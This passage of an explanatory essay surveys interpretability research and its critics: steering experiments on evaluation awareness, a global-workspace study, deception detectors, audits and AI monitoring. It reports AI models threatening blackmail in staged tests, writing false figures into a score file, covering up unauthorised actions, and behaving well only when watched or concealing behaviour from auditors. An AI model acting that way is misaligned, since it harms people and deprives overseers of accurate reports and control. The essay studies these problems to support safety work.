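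Subtracting the vectors may also have caused the misbehaviour directly. If a vector mixes "this is a test" with "behave ethically", subtracting it removes both, and the researcher will wrongly conclude that the model behaves well only when it thinks it is being tested. DeepMind's team calls this an important possibility to check but doubts that it happened here. Anthropic could not rule it out. The researchers did subtract ten random SAE features at the same strength, and none produced misconduct. An arbitrary disturbance is therefore not enough to cause it, but the chosen vectors may still contain more than evaluation awareness.

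This doubt applies to some vectors more than others. The feature for fake or suspicious content makes the model more likely to write "fraud" and "suspicious". Someone asked to delete audit files ought to find the request suspicious, so a model without that feature might behave worse for reasons unrelated to tests. The doubt applies less to the vectors made from contrasting prompts, because those prompts do not mention good or bad conduct. But when the researchers subtracted one of these vectors, the model deleted incriminating files without first reasoning aloud, as it usually does before misconduct in unsteered runs. Anthropic thought the steering might have damaged the model's reasoning somewhat.

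The financial-crime scenarios are evidence against the idea that the vectors simply make the model worse. Sonnet 4.5 rarely mentioned a test in those scenarios, and steering produced no misconduct, although the scenarios may not elicit misconduct anyway. Anthropic also looked for the effect without steering, in 1,000 runs of an earlier version of the model. Among runs that did not mention a test, the natural activity of four suspect features predicted misconduct slightly better than chance. Together, these results support the view that evaluation awareness has a real but modest effect.

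The case is weaker evidence about which methods to use. DeepMind's post stresses that SAEs did not beat a vector made from a single pair of prompts, and Nanda called ambitious reverse engineering basically useless for this job. But an SAE had first drawn attention to the relevant features. In the longer conversations, an SAE feature and a contrasting-prompt vector both increased several kinds of bad behaviour. The work also began because a researcher was curious about what steering would do, and it only later became a test. DeepMind's team says its confidence comes from many projects and does not depend on this one.

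### A focused project: removing a concept during training

Developers sometimes cannot remove a misleading cue from their training data. For example, a capable model may notice hints that it is in training and learn to behave well only when it sees them. Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang, whom the DeepMind team supervised at MATS, wanted a way to control what a model learns in such cases. Their proxy task was to fine-tune a model on data in which every example contained a misleading cue, and to keep the model from learning that cue while leaving the data unchanged.

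Several ideas failed, including one that removed the unwanted concept from the gradients, the signals that tell training how to adjust each weight. The method that worked, concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), removes the concept from the activations while the model trains. For a concept with a single direction *u* of length 1, the activations *h* become

$$h' = h - (u \cdot h)\,u$$

The product *u · h* measures how strongly the concept is present, and the subtraction reduces it to zero. The model then can't improve its performance by relying on the concept at that point in the network, so training favors other solutions. The researchers used the method to prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow task starts to misbehave in unrelated situations.

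In the companion post, the Google DeepMind team is cautious about this family of methods, which also includes adding an unwanted concept during training so that the model does not need to learn it. Enough training pressure will defeat any of them. The team expects them to work best where a model could learn either of two solutions and needs only a nudge towards one. Companies would have to change their training systems considerably to use them, and researchers should always ask whether better data would solve the problem.

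A related method has since run into the limit that the team predicted. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) identified a small set of features that controlled emergent misalignment and discouraged the model from strengthening them during fine-tuning. Across six kinds of training data, this reduced emergent misalignment by up to 95% without harming performance on the intended task. But the misalignment came back after enough fine-tuning, apparently through other features or layers. A developer using such a method would need to know how much training it can withstand.

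### An exploratory project: what reasoning training adds

Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, are ordinary "base" models that have received extra training. Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin, also supervised by the team, began with the open question of what the models learn from that training.

The researchers first measured, at each token of a reasoning model's text, how far its predictions differed from those of its base model. Large differences were rare and came mostly at the start of certain sentences, such as those where the model writes "Wait" and reconsiders. When the researchers supplied the word "Wait", the base model continued fairly well. They concluded that the base model might already be capable of backtracking but not of doing it at the right time.

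To test this, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, built a hybrid. They used a very small SAE to sort about 430,000 sentences of written reasoning into kinds of step, and for each kind trained a steering vector that made the base model produce similar sentences. The base model then wrote the answers, while the reasoning model's activations determined which vector to add and when. The score was the share of the gap between the two models that the hybrid closed:

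$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{hybrid accuracy} - \text{base accuracy}}{\text{reasoning accuracy} - \text{base accuracy}}$$

On MATH500, a set of competition problems, the base model Qwen2.5-32B scored 63.4%, the reasoning model QwQ-32B 86.4% and the hybrid 84.4%. The hybrid recovered 21 of the 23 percentage points between the two models, or 91% of the gap, with only 12% of tokens steered. Results for other pairs varied widely. A hybrid based on Llama-3.1-8B recovered 56% of the gap on primary-school problems and 3.5% on MATH500.

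The control experiments weaken the claim about timing. The hybrid also used a general vector that captured the overall style of a reasoning model's answers, and that vector alone raised accuracy to 76.8%, a gain of 13.4 of the 21 points. Adding the vectors for particular kinds of step at random moments gave 77.8%, so choosing the right moments added about 6.6 points. The reasoning model also influenced the wording somewhat, because the researchers tried several steering strengths at each step and kept the token that the reasoning model found most likely.

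*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) reports that a backtracking vector extracted from a base model made the corresponding reasoning model backtrack, but had no such effect on the base model itself. The two models seem to share a representation that only the reasoning model uses for backtracking. If so, training taught the reasoning model a new use for an existing representation, not just when to use abilities it already had.

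The machine-learning conference ICML selected a revised version of *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* as a spotlight paper in 2026. The revision covers nine pairs of models, up from five. In four pairs, the reasoning model learned by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. In another four, it learned by imitating another model's written reasoning, and in the last pair it learned by a mix of the two. The wider range matters because Venhoff and colleagues first based their claim about reinforcement learning on QwQ-32B alone.

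The project is mixed evidence for the team's approach. A numerical task showed how unevenly the hybrid worked across pairs of models, which a persuasive description of a few examples might have hidden. But the 91% in the first version's abstract was its best result and not typical of the other pairs. A proxy task protects researchers from fooling themselves only if they try it on enough models.

### Quick wins, giving up and Google

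Critics say that short projects with measurable results sacrifice breakthroughs, and the researcher Richard Ngo raised a version of this objection in a comment on the team's post. The team accepts that this may be true. Its members disagree about how much undirected research the field needs, and they want some people to keep doing it. But they think curiosity-driven science attracts more researchers than its value justifies, because people enjoy it. They describe the two-week limit as a point for deciding whether to continue. Researchers can work on a hard problem for much longer if they keep trying new approaches, and some work, such as designing new kinds of network, needs more time.

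The team answers "Maybe?" to the charge that it has given up. It has given up on complete reverse engineering but not on making AGI go well, and it considers its new approach a more promising way to do that. This reply depends on today's models being a reasonable guide to later ones, which Gao doubts. The team expects the first truly dangerous systems to be fairly similar to current language models. If they are not, it sees little reason to think that ambitious work will carry over much better, except on topics that have stayed relevant across many kinds of network, such as superposition.

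Others suspected that the team needed to prove its usefulness to Google. The team replies that it has a lot of freedom to pursue long-term impact, and it distinguishes its proxy tasks from applied work such as catching present-day misuse, which aims to solve the immediate problem. People rarely judge their own incentives well, so this reply is weak evidence by itself. Stronger evidence against the suspicion is that Buck Shlegeris, Stephen Casper and Jacob Steinhardt, who work outside the AGI companies, had argued for broadly the same approach.

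The team argues that the next person to enter the field should probably choose pragmatic work. That advice depends on how many researchers already do ambitious work. The team is least sure of this number, which it admits is hard to tell. It does not want ambitious work to stop, and will count it as a success if reverse engineering produces a complicated method that verifiably does better on an important task.

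## The case for curiosity-driven science of frontier models

Google DeepMind's team admires the work of Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic, which usually starts from an open question instead of a proxy task. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the group's method, drawing on Lindsey's comparison of the two approaches. The researchers pick an interesting question or an odd behavior in a new model, then try features, probes, steering and prefilled answers until they understand what is happening. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not much help along the way, and is wary of focusing on them too much.

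For example, when researchers steered Claude Sonnet 4.5, several vectors stopped the model from writing that it was being tested but did not lead it to blackmail anyone, so a score for suppressing such remarks would not have picked out the interesting vectors. Scoring vectors by how much blackmail they caused would have been worse, because the researchers wanted an unbiased measurement of the model's behavior.

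### What is the Assistant?

A chatbot is a language model that has learned to write the replies of a particular character, usually called the Assistant. Christina Lu led a project under Lindsey's supervision that began with the question "What is the Assistant?" The team spent a month or two trying things without a clear goal. Eventually they noticed that the first principal component of the model's activations, the direction along which the activations vary most, seemed to be an "assistant vector".

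Only then did the project acquire objective tasks. The team asked whether holding the assistant vector at a high value would make the model better at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its safety training, and less prone to strange flattery, without making it less capable. If *u* is the direction, with length 1, and *c* is the chosen value, holding it there means replacing the activations *h* with

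$$h' = h + (c - u \cdot h)\,u$$

If an activation measures 2 along the direction and *c* is 5, the researchers add three units of *u* and change nothing else. Calling a direction "assistant" is an interpretation, and these tests could have shown that interpretation to be wrong or useless. DeepMind's team thinks the tests turned loose exploration into concrete results, but concedes that the project might have failed if Lu's team had started by looking for a proxy task.

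DeepMind's researchers attribute the success of Lindsey's group to good taste in research questions and early access to new models and private training data. People who are among the first to look inside a new model are likely to find something, so strict time limits matter less for them. The DeepMind researchers doubt that many of their readers have these advantages. The group's record is also hard to interpret, because its published successes don't show how many months of exploration led nowhere.

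### Curiosity without a practical reason

David Bau, who leads an interpretability laboratory at Northeastern University, goes further than Lindsey. His *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025) answers DeepMind's post with a story about Venetian glass. By 1600, the glassmakers of Murano were selling spectacles, which Bau compares to pragmatic interpretability. In 1609 Galileo ground his own lenses and raised the telescope's magnification from three-fold to twenty-fold. The Venetian senators doubled his salary after he showed them ships fifty miles away. He then pointed the telescope at the sky, which had no practical use, and saw the moons of Jupiter.

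Bau thinks AI offers a similar opportunity. Human minds used to be the only clear example of rational thought, and researchers now have a second one that they can take apart. Bau wants them to ask what thinking, belief and meaning are, even if the answers have no application. But Bau gives the highest priority instead to research that helps people understand more of the world themselves, for instance by teaching them things that only an AI system has learned.

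A reader objected that Galileo was not idly curious, since he hoped to find evidence on whether the Earth goes round the Sun. Bau agreed and revised the text. The correction brings Bau closer to DeepMind's team, which also wants researchers to test their ideas against something external. But Galileo's question was about astronomy, and he would not have arrived at it by planning how to help Venice.

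### A worked case: the words Claude does not write

In July 2026, Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), a large study that began with a question from neuroscience. According to global workspace theory, the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel without our awareness. Information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a small shared workspace that the other processes can read, and people can usually put such information into words. Gurnee and colleagues looked for internal representations that Claude could put into words, then asked whether they had the other properties of a workspace.

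The team's method, the Jacobian lens, looks for the direction in a model's activations that makes it more likely to write a given word, either now or later. The researchers took a thousand prompts and calculated how a small change at one layer would affect the final layer:

$$J_\ell = \text{average of } \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}$$

Here *h<sub>ℓ,t</sub>* is the activations at layer *ℓ* and token *t*, and *t′* is the same token or a later one. Averaging separates the model's general readiness to output a word from the way one particular prompt uses it. The model already has a matrix, *W<sub>U</sub>*, that turns final-layer activations into a score for every token in its vocabulary, so each row of *W<sub>U</sub>J<sub>ℓ</sub>* is a direction *v* for one token. The highest-scoring tokens form a readable list. The team calls combinations of a few of these directions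 the J-space.

In the main experiment, Claude had to complete the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". "Spider" appeared on the list in the middle layers, although neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word. The researchers then measured how much of the spider and ant directions the activations contained, and exchanged the two amounts:

$$h' = h + (c_{\text{spider}} - c_{\text{ant}})(v_{\text{ant}} - v_{\text{spider}})$$

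If the amounts of "spider" and "ant" were 5 and 1, the swap would remove four units of "spider" and add four of "ant". The swap changed Claude's answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unspoken intermediate step, similar swaps produced the intended answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The spider direction might have worked because it already partly encoded the answer, "8", so the researchers also swapped the answers directly. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swaps of the answer, which suggests that Claude identified the animal first and then used it to work out the number of legs.

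In another test, the researchers built a representation of each intermediate concept from average activations, without using the lens, and divided it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part typically accounted for only 10% to 15% of the concept's variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the outside part changed the answer in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers prevented the J-space from changing in response. This is good evidence that this kind of reasoning depends mostly on a small share of the activations.

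The J-space matters less for routine tasks. The team gave Claude eight passages and, in the J-space, replaced each passage's language with another, such as Spanish with French. When asked to name the language of a Spanish passage, Claude answered "French", and when asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, it answered "Victor Hugo". But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. In other tests, the researchers removed the ten most active J-space directions at each token across a range of layers. At the strongest setting, performance on two-step reasoning fell almost to zero, but Claude could still classify sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions. It also did much better on mathematics problems when it could write out its steps, presumably because it no longer had to hold them internally.

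### Tasks at the end

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) applies the lens to safety problems. In a staged scenario that gives Sonnet 4.5 a chance to blackmail an executive, "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the J-space before the model had written anything. When the researchers removed those patterns and related ones, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. During the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, "manipulation" appeared as the model wrote false figures into a score file.

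The study also led to a new training method. If Claude reasons with representations of things it might say, then changing what it would say should change how it reasons. The researchers trained a model only on the answers it would give if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect on its ethics. The model then behaved less dishonestly in uninterrupted tasks. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in its J-space, and removing them undid most of the improvement. This result is the project's strongest support for curiosity-driven work, because the method came from a prediction of the theory and changed measurable behaviour.

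Other results are more mixed. Gurnee and colleagues tested whether many different processes read the same representation by asking the model for several facts about each of various countries, months, animals and numbers. Swapping the subject's representation for another's changed the answer correctly in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. The swaps worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. The basic lens can find only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the network. In October, Anthropic reported that some positions in the text had been corrupting the average, and introduced a version of the lens that groups similar activations and mostly ignores the groups that give poor readings.

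The older logit lens is a simpler tool that applies *W<sub>U</sub>* directly to the middle layers, without *J<sub>ℓ</sub>*. The team found that it captures much of the same structure, somewhat less reliably. A DeepMind researcher who tried the simplest method first could also have found the silent words, though perhaps without the experiments based on the theory.

*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) includes an assessment by two of the neuroscientists who developed workspace theory, who call the study a landmark in consciousness research. But Claude's J-space at first seemed to hold about 25 concepts at once, while human working memory holds three or four items. Later analysis found only about six separate ideas, because many of the 25 were facets of the same idea. The brain also sustains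 its workspace with signals that loop back, which Claude mostly lacks. Anthropic does not claim that the results show whether Claude has experiences. Nanda replicated some of the findings on a model with public weights, so they do not depend entirely on access to Claude.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced that the team had substantially changed its priorities over the past year. It had mainly aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on new ways to describe model cognition at different levels of detail. Full decomposition has proved difficult, while tools that translate activations into text have improved enough for Anthropic to use them in monitoring.

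Lindsey argues mainly from the behaviour of recent models. Developers have relied on reading what a model writes, including its chain of thought, but models now do more reasoning that does not appear there. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic therefore wants monitors that read activations directly.

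AI systems, including Claude, have also attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. After such an incident, developers have to find the cause and explain it to the public. The explanation often depends on what the model was thinking when it acted, which is a natural question for interpretability. Lindsey is also concerned that alignment training often generalises poorly. Efforts to shape Claude's character may change its behaviour only in a narrow range of situations, so developers need to predict what their training will do elsewhere. The team also still does basic science on how models think and generalise.

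Anthropic's team now chooses work for its effect on safety and accepts partial explanations, as DeepMind did a year earlier. But Anthropic's time horizon is much shorter than DeepMind's ten years. Some of its work, such as investigating real incidents, also needs no proxy task, though the methods may prove useful later.

The two teams also emphasised different methods. In 2025 DeepMind's team was pleasantly surprised by how much it could learn from a model's written reasoning, and no longer believed that studying the model's internals was inherently more rigorous. A year later, Lindsey argued for studying internals partly because written reasoning was becoming less informative. The two views are compatible, because DeepMind recommends simple methods only while they work. Still, a team that had worked only on problems that simple methods could solve would have less to offer once those methods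 began to fail.

### Ngo and Shah on science and engineering

Richard Ngo criticized DeepMind's way of choosing projects in a comment on its post. He thinks reasoning about theories of change, comparative advantage and ten-year payoffs steers people away from important discoveries, which often come from open-ended curiosity. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, especially before they had worked out the theories.

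Ngo also complained that much of AI safety had become "marginalist", but later regretted the word because it combined two complaints. The first is that some work, such as frightening demonstrations for politicians, does not try to make AI systems better aligned. The second is that other work does try, but uses engineering where Ngo would prefer science. Ngo uses "science" to mean work that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence and that, if it succeeds, lets people know in advance that a system will be safe. Ambitious interpretability was an attempt at this. Pragmatic interpretability is nominally engineering, and Ngo fears that it will drift towards persuasion. For example, research on evaluation awareness might end up mainly supplying evidence to politicians and company leaders.

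Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that the "vast, vast majority" of the world's progress is incremental, so anyone who thinks incremental work can succeed should usually prefer it. Shah listed several kinds of engineering that might prevent a catastrophe, including monitoring chains of thought and interpreting reasoning models, but accepted that people might not know in advance whether they had succeeded. Shah also pointed out that Ngo's "engineering" includes much of what universities call science.

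Ngo and Shah are closer than they first appear. Ngo does not believe that everyone will die unless researchers understand intelligence from first principles, and accepts that engineering may reduce the risk. Shah thinks any part of the field, including the scientific part, has at least a 10% chance of making things worse. They disagree about engineering as a whole, which Shah expects to reduce the risk substantially. Ngo can't tell whether model evaluations or most governance work do good or harm, and wants researchers to choose work that is robustly positive. The only clear examples Ngo sees in AI safety are mechanistic interpretability and agent foundations, the mathematical study of goal-directed systems.

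Shah found this hard to reconcile with Ngo's estimate that the chance of catastrophe is below 50%. Shah's model of a complex problem is an S-shaped curve, on which effort makes the most difference in the middle. In its standard form, the chance of success *p* depends on how favourable the situation is, *x*:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

A small improvement in *x* raises *p* by about *p*(1 − *p*) times the improvement. If *x* rises by 0.1, the chance of success goes up by about 2.5 percentage points when it starts at 50%, but by only 0.1 points at 1%. Someone who thinks success is fairly likely should therefore expect ordinary improvements to help. Shah mentioned some exceptions, such as the view that people can barely tell which changes are improvements, but doubted that anyone really held such views.

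That exception is close to what Ngo had said about evaluations and governance, so they mainly disagree about whether researchers can tell which engineering work helps. Proxy tasks do not settle this, because a high score shows that a method works on the task but not that using it makes the world safer. The workspace study revealed something general about how a model reasons, as Ngo wants, but its approximate lens cannot show in advance that a model is safe, so the study does not fully fit either side's position.

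Another commenter questioned whether curiosity deserves this trust, since it had driven most of the AI progress that created the danger. Ngo answered that early AI researchers had tried to understand cognition, and that the field set this goal aside when deep learning produced scores that were easier to measure. Ngo admitted that this kind of explanation is easy to construct after the fact.

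## The case that the work does little for AI safety

Richard Ngo counts mechanistic interpretability among the few kinds of AI safety research that clearly do good. Others who worry about the same dangers think it does little to reduce them, and some think it could make them worse. These critics mostly attack its theories of impact, which are stated paths from a piece of research to a lower risk of catastrophe, such as "researchers learn to recognise deception inside a model, so developers do not release a deceptive one".

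Nanda, then at Anthropic, collected 19 such theories in 2022 in *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*. Most of them fall into five groups:

| Group | How the research would reduce risk |
|---|---|
| Detecting deception | Researchers recognise deceptive reasoning in a model whose behaviour looks good |
| Auditing before release | Developers inspect a finished model, and regulators or rival companies can check it too |
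| Improving training | Researchers see why a model gives bad answers, or reward it for having good reasons as well as good answers |
| Predicting future systems | General principles of how networks change with size help researchers anticipate sudden new abilities |
| Building the field | Real examples of feared failures persuade doubters, and AI researchers come to expect that developers understand what they build |

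Another idea, microscope AI, is to learn what a model has discovered by studying its internals, without ever deploying it as an agent.

A small discussion group rated the theories on a list that Nanda had written in one to three hours. The group gave its highest rating to the general theory that seeing why a model goes wrong would speed up other safety research, followed by detecting deception and then auditing. Nanda later said that researchers do better to keep several theories in mind than to work backwards from a single fragile one.

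### Segerie's objections

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) disputed most of the list. Segerie taught AI safety courses and regretted steering too many students towards interpretability. The paper's central claim is that, for any safety goal, a method that does not look inside the model will probably work better than interpretability.

Nanda used the induction head as an example of how interpretability could help predict models' abilities. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it. Models acquire this ability abruptly during training, so they might acquire others abruptly too. Segerie objected that researchers could see the jump by measuring the model's errors and having it copy random sequences. Looking inside the model showed only that the jump coincided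 with the appearance of induction heads. Researchers also observed grokking, in which a network that has memorised its training examples suddenly starts to solve new ones, before they explained it. If explanations always come after the discovery, they are little use for forecasting.

That premise has since weakened. Gao's team used a circuit to predict bracket errors before looking for them, and Anthropic's workspace study predicted that a new kind of training would change how a model behaved. But these predictions were about existing models, while the theory of impact requires researchers to predict what later models will be able to do.

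Segerie is most confident in rejecting enumerative safety, the hope that researchers could list all of a model's features and check each one for danger. A feature that responds to guns may belong to a dangerous system or to one that merely recognises weapons. Developers fear abilities such as hacking, which depend on many ordinary features working together. A model's awareness of its own situation might rely on features for the date, its location and its users' needs, and removing those would make it less useful. So even a complete and accurate list would not show whether the model was safe. The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggests a better use for features. Anthropic's researchers looked for those that had grown during training, so they did not have to judge each one in isolation.

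Segerie also doubted microscope AI, because a study of the chess program AlphaZero had tested only for concepts that another program, Stockfish, already used. Later in 2023, Schut and colleagues extracted new concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to skilled chess players, whose play improved. This is a clear counterexample, although the result is more useful for chess than for safety.

### Casper's engineering test

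Stephen Casper, also writing in 2023, criticised the field's standards. He argued that an interpretability tool is a means to an end, so researchers should compare it with every other way of reaching that end. In his view, most of the prominent papers instead studied toy problems without justifying the choice, relied on large amounts of expert labour, and had not produced tools that engineers would choose over the alternatives. He concluded that exploratory work should continue but no longer take up most of the effort, and that the field needed benchmarks and automated ways of generating hypotheses.

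One of Casper's examples was the well-known GPT-2 circuit that completes a sentence with the right name. Its discoverers described the procedure as finding all the names so far, removing any that occur twice, and giving the one that is left. Casper tried a text in which Alice tells Bob that Charlie has a birthday and would like roller skates, and the model then has to name the person Bob gives skates to. The text names Bob and Charlie twice each but Alice only once, so the procedure gives "Alice". GPT-2 correctly answers "Charlie". The circuit explained how GPT-2 completes a restricted set of sentences, but not its wider ability to supply the right name.

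Casper also warned that researchers can find a subnetwork for almost any task by deleting whatever does not help with it. Drori's 2026 experiments supported this warning, as a search found a circuit for a rule that the model had no reason to have learned. Google DeepMind's team has adopted much of Casper's remedy by comparing its methods with simpler methods on outside tasks. This criticism has held up best of the early ones, but it is an argument for changing how researchers work, and Casper considered the existing research valuable.

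### Complexity and the track record

AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott, argues that reverse engineering is the wrong approach in principle. Large models are complex systems, with huge numbers of components that interact weakly. Scientists usually study such systems from the top down, as meteorologists do when they forecast the weather without tracing molecules.

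Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that people can use an explanation only if it is short, perhaps a paragraph, or about a kilobyte of text. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, at least a billion times as much. If a paragraph could capture what the weights do, developers could have built a far smaller model. A readable explanation must therefore leave out rare cases, which are often where the risks lie.

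This is a strong argument against expecting a short account of a whole model, but a weaker one against expecting a short answer to one question, such as whether a model has recognised a test. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) replied to the general worry about complexity by arguing that biologists are not discouraged by living things, and that networks should be easier to understand because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built. But a deterministic system can still lack a short description. A commenter on Nanda's 2025 essay *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, who had experience in neuroscience, doubted that easier experiments and full access to a network would remove the basic problems that hold neuroscience back.

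Nanda answered a similar objection in the interview with Wiblin. A model sometimes has a single direction for a concept as abstract as the economic forces in wartime Britain, whereas no atom corresponds to those forces. Researchers who start from components may therefore reach high-level concepts sooner than the comparison with molecules suggests.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also judge the field by its record. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered most, barely changed when researchers set some of a model's layers to random values. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence until researchers tried another dataset. A DeepMind team spent months studying how the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla did one task, and the components it found worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott call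 the returns "roughly nonexistent" and want the field to receive fewer resources.

The record is better than these criticisms suggest. Saliency maps explain single decisions, so they fall outside the strict definition of mechanistic interpretability. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which finds and changes patterns of activity across many neurons. DeepMind's team counts similar methods, such as probes and steering, as part of its own work, so the disagreement is partly about which successes belong to the field. Anthropic's team later turned away from full decomposition as well, which supports the critics on that point.

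### Finding deception

The best-known argument that interpretability helps safety is that a deceptive model can give testers the answers they hope for, but faking the computations behind those answers should be harder, so developers should examine the computations. Nanda used to believe that this made interpretability a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. The 2025 essay, prompted by Amodei's call for an "MRI" for AI, explains why he changed his mind.

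Nanda thinks people hold behavioural tests to a strict standard that they don't apply to interpretability. Researchers can miss features or misread the ones they find, and they have no independent record of a model's actual reasoning to check their results against. A capable model might also learn to arrange its computations so that interpretability tools fail. Unless there is a breakthrough, Nanda expects neither behavioural tests nor interpretability to give high reliability for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He suggests a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe as a rough definition of high reliability.

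Finding deception is also easier than ruling it out. Suppose, for illustration, that one model in ten is deceptive, and that a detector raises an alarm for half of the deceptive models and 1% of the honest ones. Then

$$P(\text{deceptive} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.5}{0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.01} \approx 85\%$$

$$P(\text{deceptive} \mid \text{no alarm}) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.5}{0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.99} \approx 5\%$$

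An alarm from the detector raises the probability of deception from 10% to 85%, but silence lowers it only to 5%. Developers can treat silence as strong evidence of honesty only if they know that the detector rarely misses deception.

Researchers cannot yet measure well how reliably detectors identify deception by AI models. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, point out that testing a detector requires examples that researchers can confidently label as deceptive or honest. The dangerous kind of deception is strategic, meaning that a system systematically tries to create a false belief to achieve something. Many supposed examples may be something else. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may have acquired only a reflex, and a model told to play a secret agent may be acting a part. A prompt can also change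 what a model believes, so that its false statement is sincere. To distinguish these cases from strategic deception, researchers have to vary what the model believes about its situation and see whether its behaviour changes accordingly. The same difficulty affects detection methods that do not examine a model's internals, such as asking the model whether it has just lied.

An audit may also miss a deceptive model because the model has not yet formed a plot, in which case even a perfect reading of its current thoughts would not reveal one. Segerie quotes the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, who compares a deceptive model to a factory cleaning robot that has no plan for what it would do in a jungle. A model that has never had an opportunity to seize power need not have planned how to use one, and may just behave well whenever someone is watching.

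A commenter on Nanda's essay suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out whatever might be hiding in the rest. Another commenter replied that no explanation so far had accounted for more than about 20% to 50% of even the tiny part of a model it addressed. Nanda thought the idea might help if it ever became feasible, but he warned that an SAE's reconstruction might carry over unwanted behaviour through the exact strengths of its features, even if researchers thought they understood each feature.

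Nanda still wants developers to use interpretability as one layer of defence among several. Suppose two monitors each miss 20% of dangerous actions. If their misses are independent, only 4% of the actions get past both, but if they miss the same ones, 20% still get past. A method that is no better than the others can add a lot if it fails in different cases. Probes take little compute, so developers could run one on everything a model does and pass suspicious cases to a slower check that needs more compute. Nanda told Wiblin that finding deceptive AI even "mediumly reliably" would be very helpful.

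In 2025 Nanda thought that reading a model's chain of thought was probably a better first choice. In 2023 Segerie had put a 60% chance on powerful models having to do their important reasoning in fairly readable text. Lindsey has since reported that recent models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. This weakens the critics' main alternative and makes detectors that read activations more valuable, though they may be no more reliable than before.

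A commenter who works on AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are untrustworthy, argued that developers may need to convince other people that a model is deceptive, and that evidence from activations may not persuade them. The commenter added that developers may also have to keep using a model they know is scheming, and that detecting its deception does not tell them how to do that safely.

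### Uses in audits

Segerie thought that if DeepMind announced it had found deception in a GPT-style model, it would probably have done so through ordinary prompting. Audits since then give this view some support. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025) reports that Anthropic researchers trained a goal into a model and that three of four teams discovered it. The teams used SAEs, but also behavioural attacks and searches of the training data.

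In a larger comparison, AI agents used 13 sets of tools to audit 56 models with hidden behaviours. The agents did best with tools for questioning the model without examining its internals. Interpretability tools helped with the models that were easiest to audit, but the same tools often made the agents do worse on models trained more robustly to conceal their behaviour. Some tools produced accurate clues that the agents failed to use well.

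Potts, who defends the field, conceded in August 2025 that it had no safety success to point to. When an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model extremely flattering, people noticed from its behaviour, traced the causes by informal analysis, and fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody used circuits or activations to find or fix the problem. If Potts's livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, Potts would rely on large teams of people and AIs attacking the model from the outside, and would treat interpretability as a long-term investment for when those tests start to fail.

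Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 a month later. The steering experiments showed that the model's good test results depended partly on recognising the tests, which observing its behaviour alone could not have shown as directly. Anthropic has since used interpretability to audit Claude Opus 4.6 and to investigate real incidents. These uses contradict the claim that the field has no practical value for safety. They helped Anthropic interpret its tests, but the findings did not stop the company from releasing either audited model, so it is hard to say how much they reduced the risk.

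### Faster AI progress

Potts's evidence that interpretability improves models also supports critics' worry that it advances AI capabilities. The discovery of induction heads led to better state space models, an alternative to the transformer, and work on "register" tokens improved transformers for images. Segerie also cites induction heads and a method, similar to the logit lens, that makes models run faster. Companies can easily measure whether a finding makes a model more capable, but not whether it makes one safer, so they will probably find it easier to use published research to improve capabilities. Segerie concludes that a theory of impact has to show a net benefit. Nate Soares, another critic, urged researchers to keep their work private if it could significantly advance capabilities.

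Casper set the same requirement in a later essay and thought no interpretability research had yet met it. But Casper expected these tools to favour defenders, because removing an ability from a model should be much easier than adding one.

The examples show that the effect exists, but not that it is large. Nanda told Wiblin that the last decade of progress came from very simple ideas and enormous amounts of data and computing power. If so, interpretability has probably contributed little to that progress so far. The worry is also hard to reconcile with the complaint that interpretability achieves nothing, although a critic could consistently believe that its findings help only where success is easy to measure.

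### Teaching models to hide

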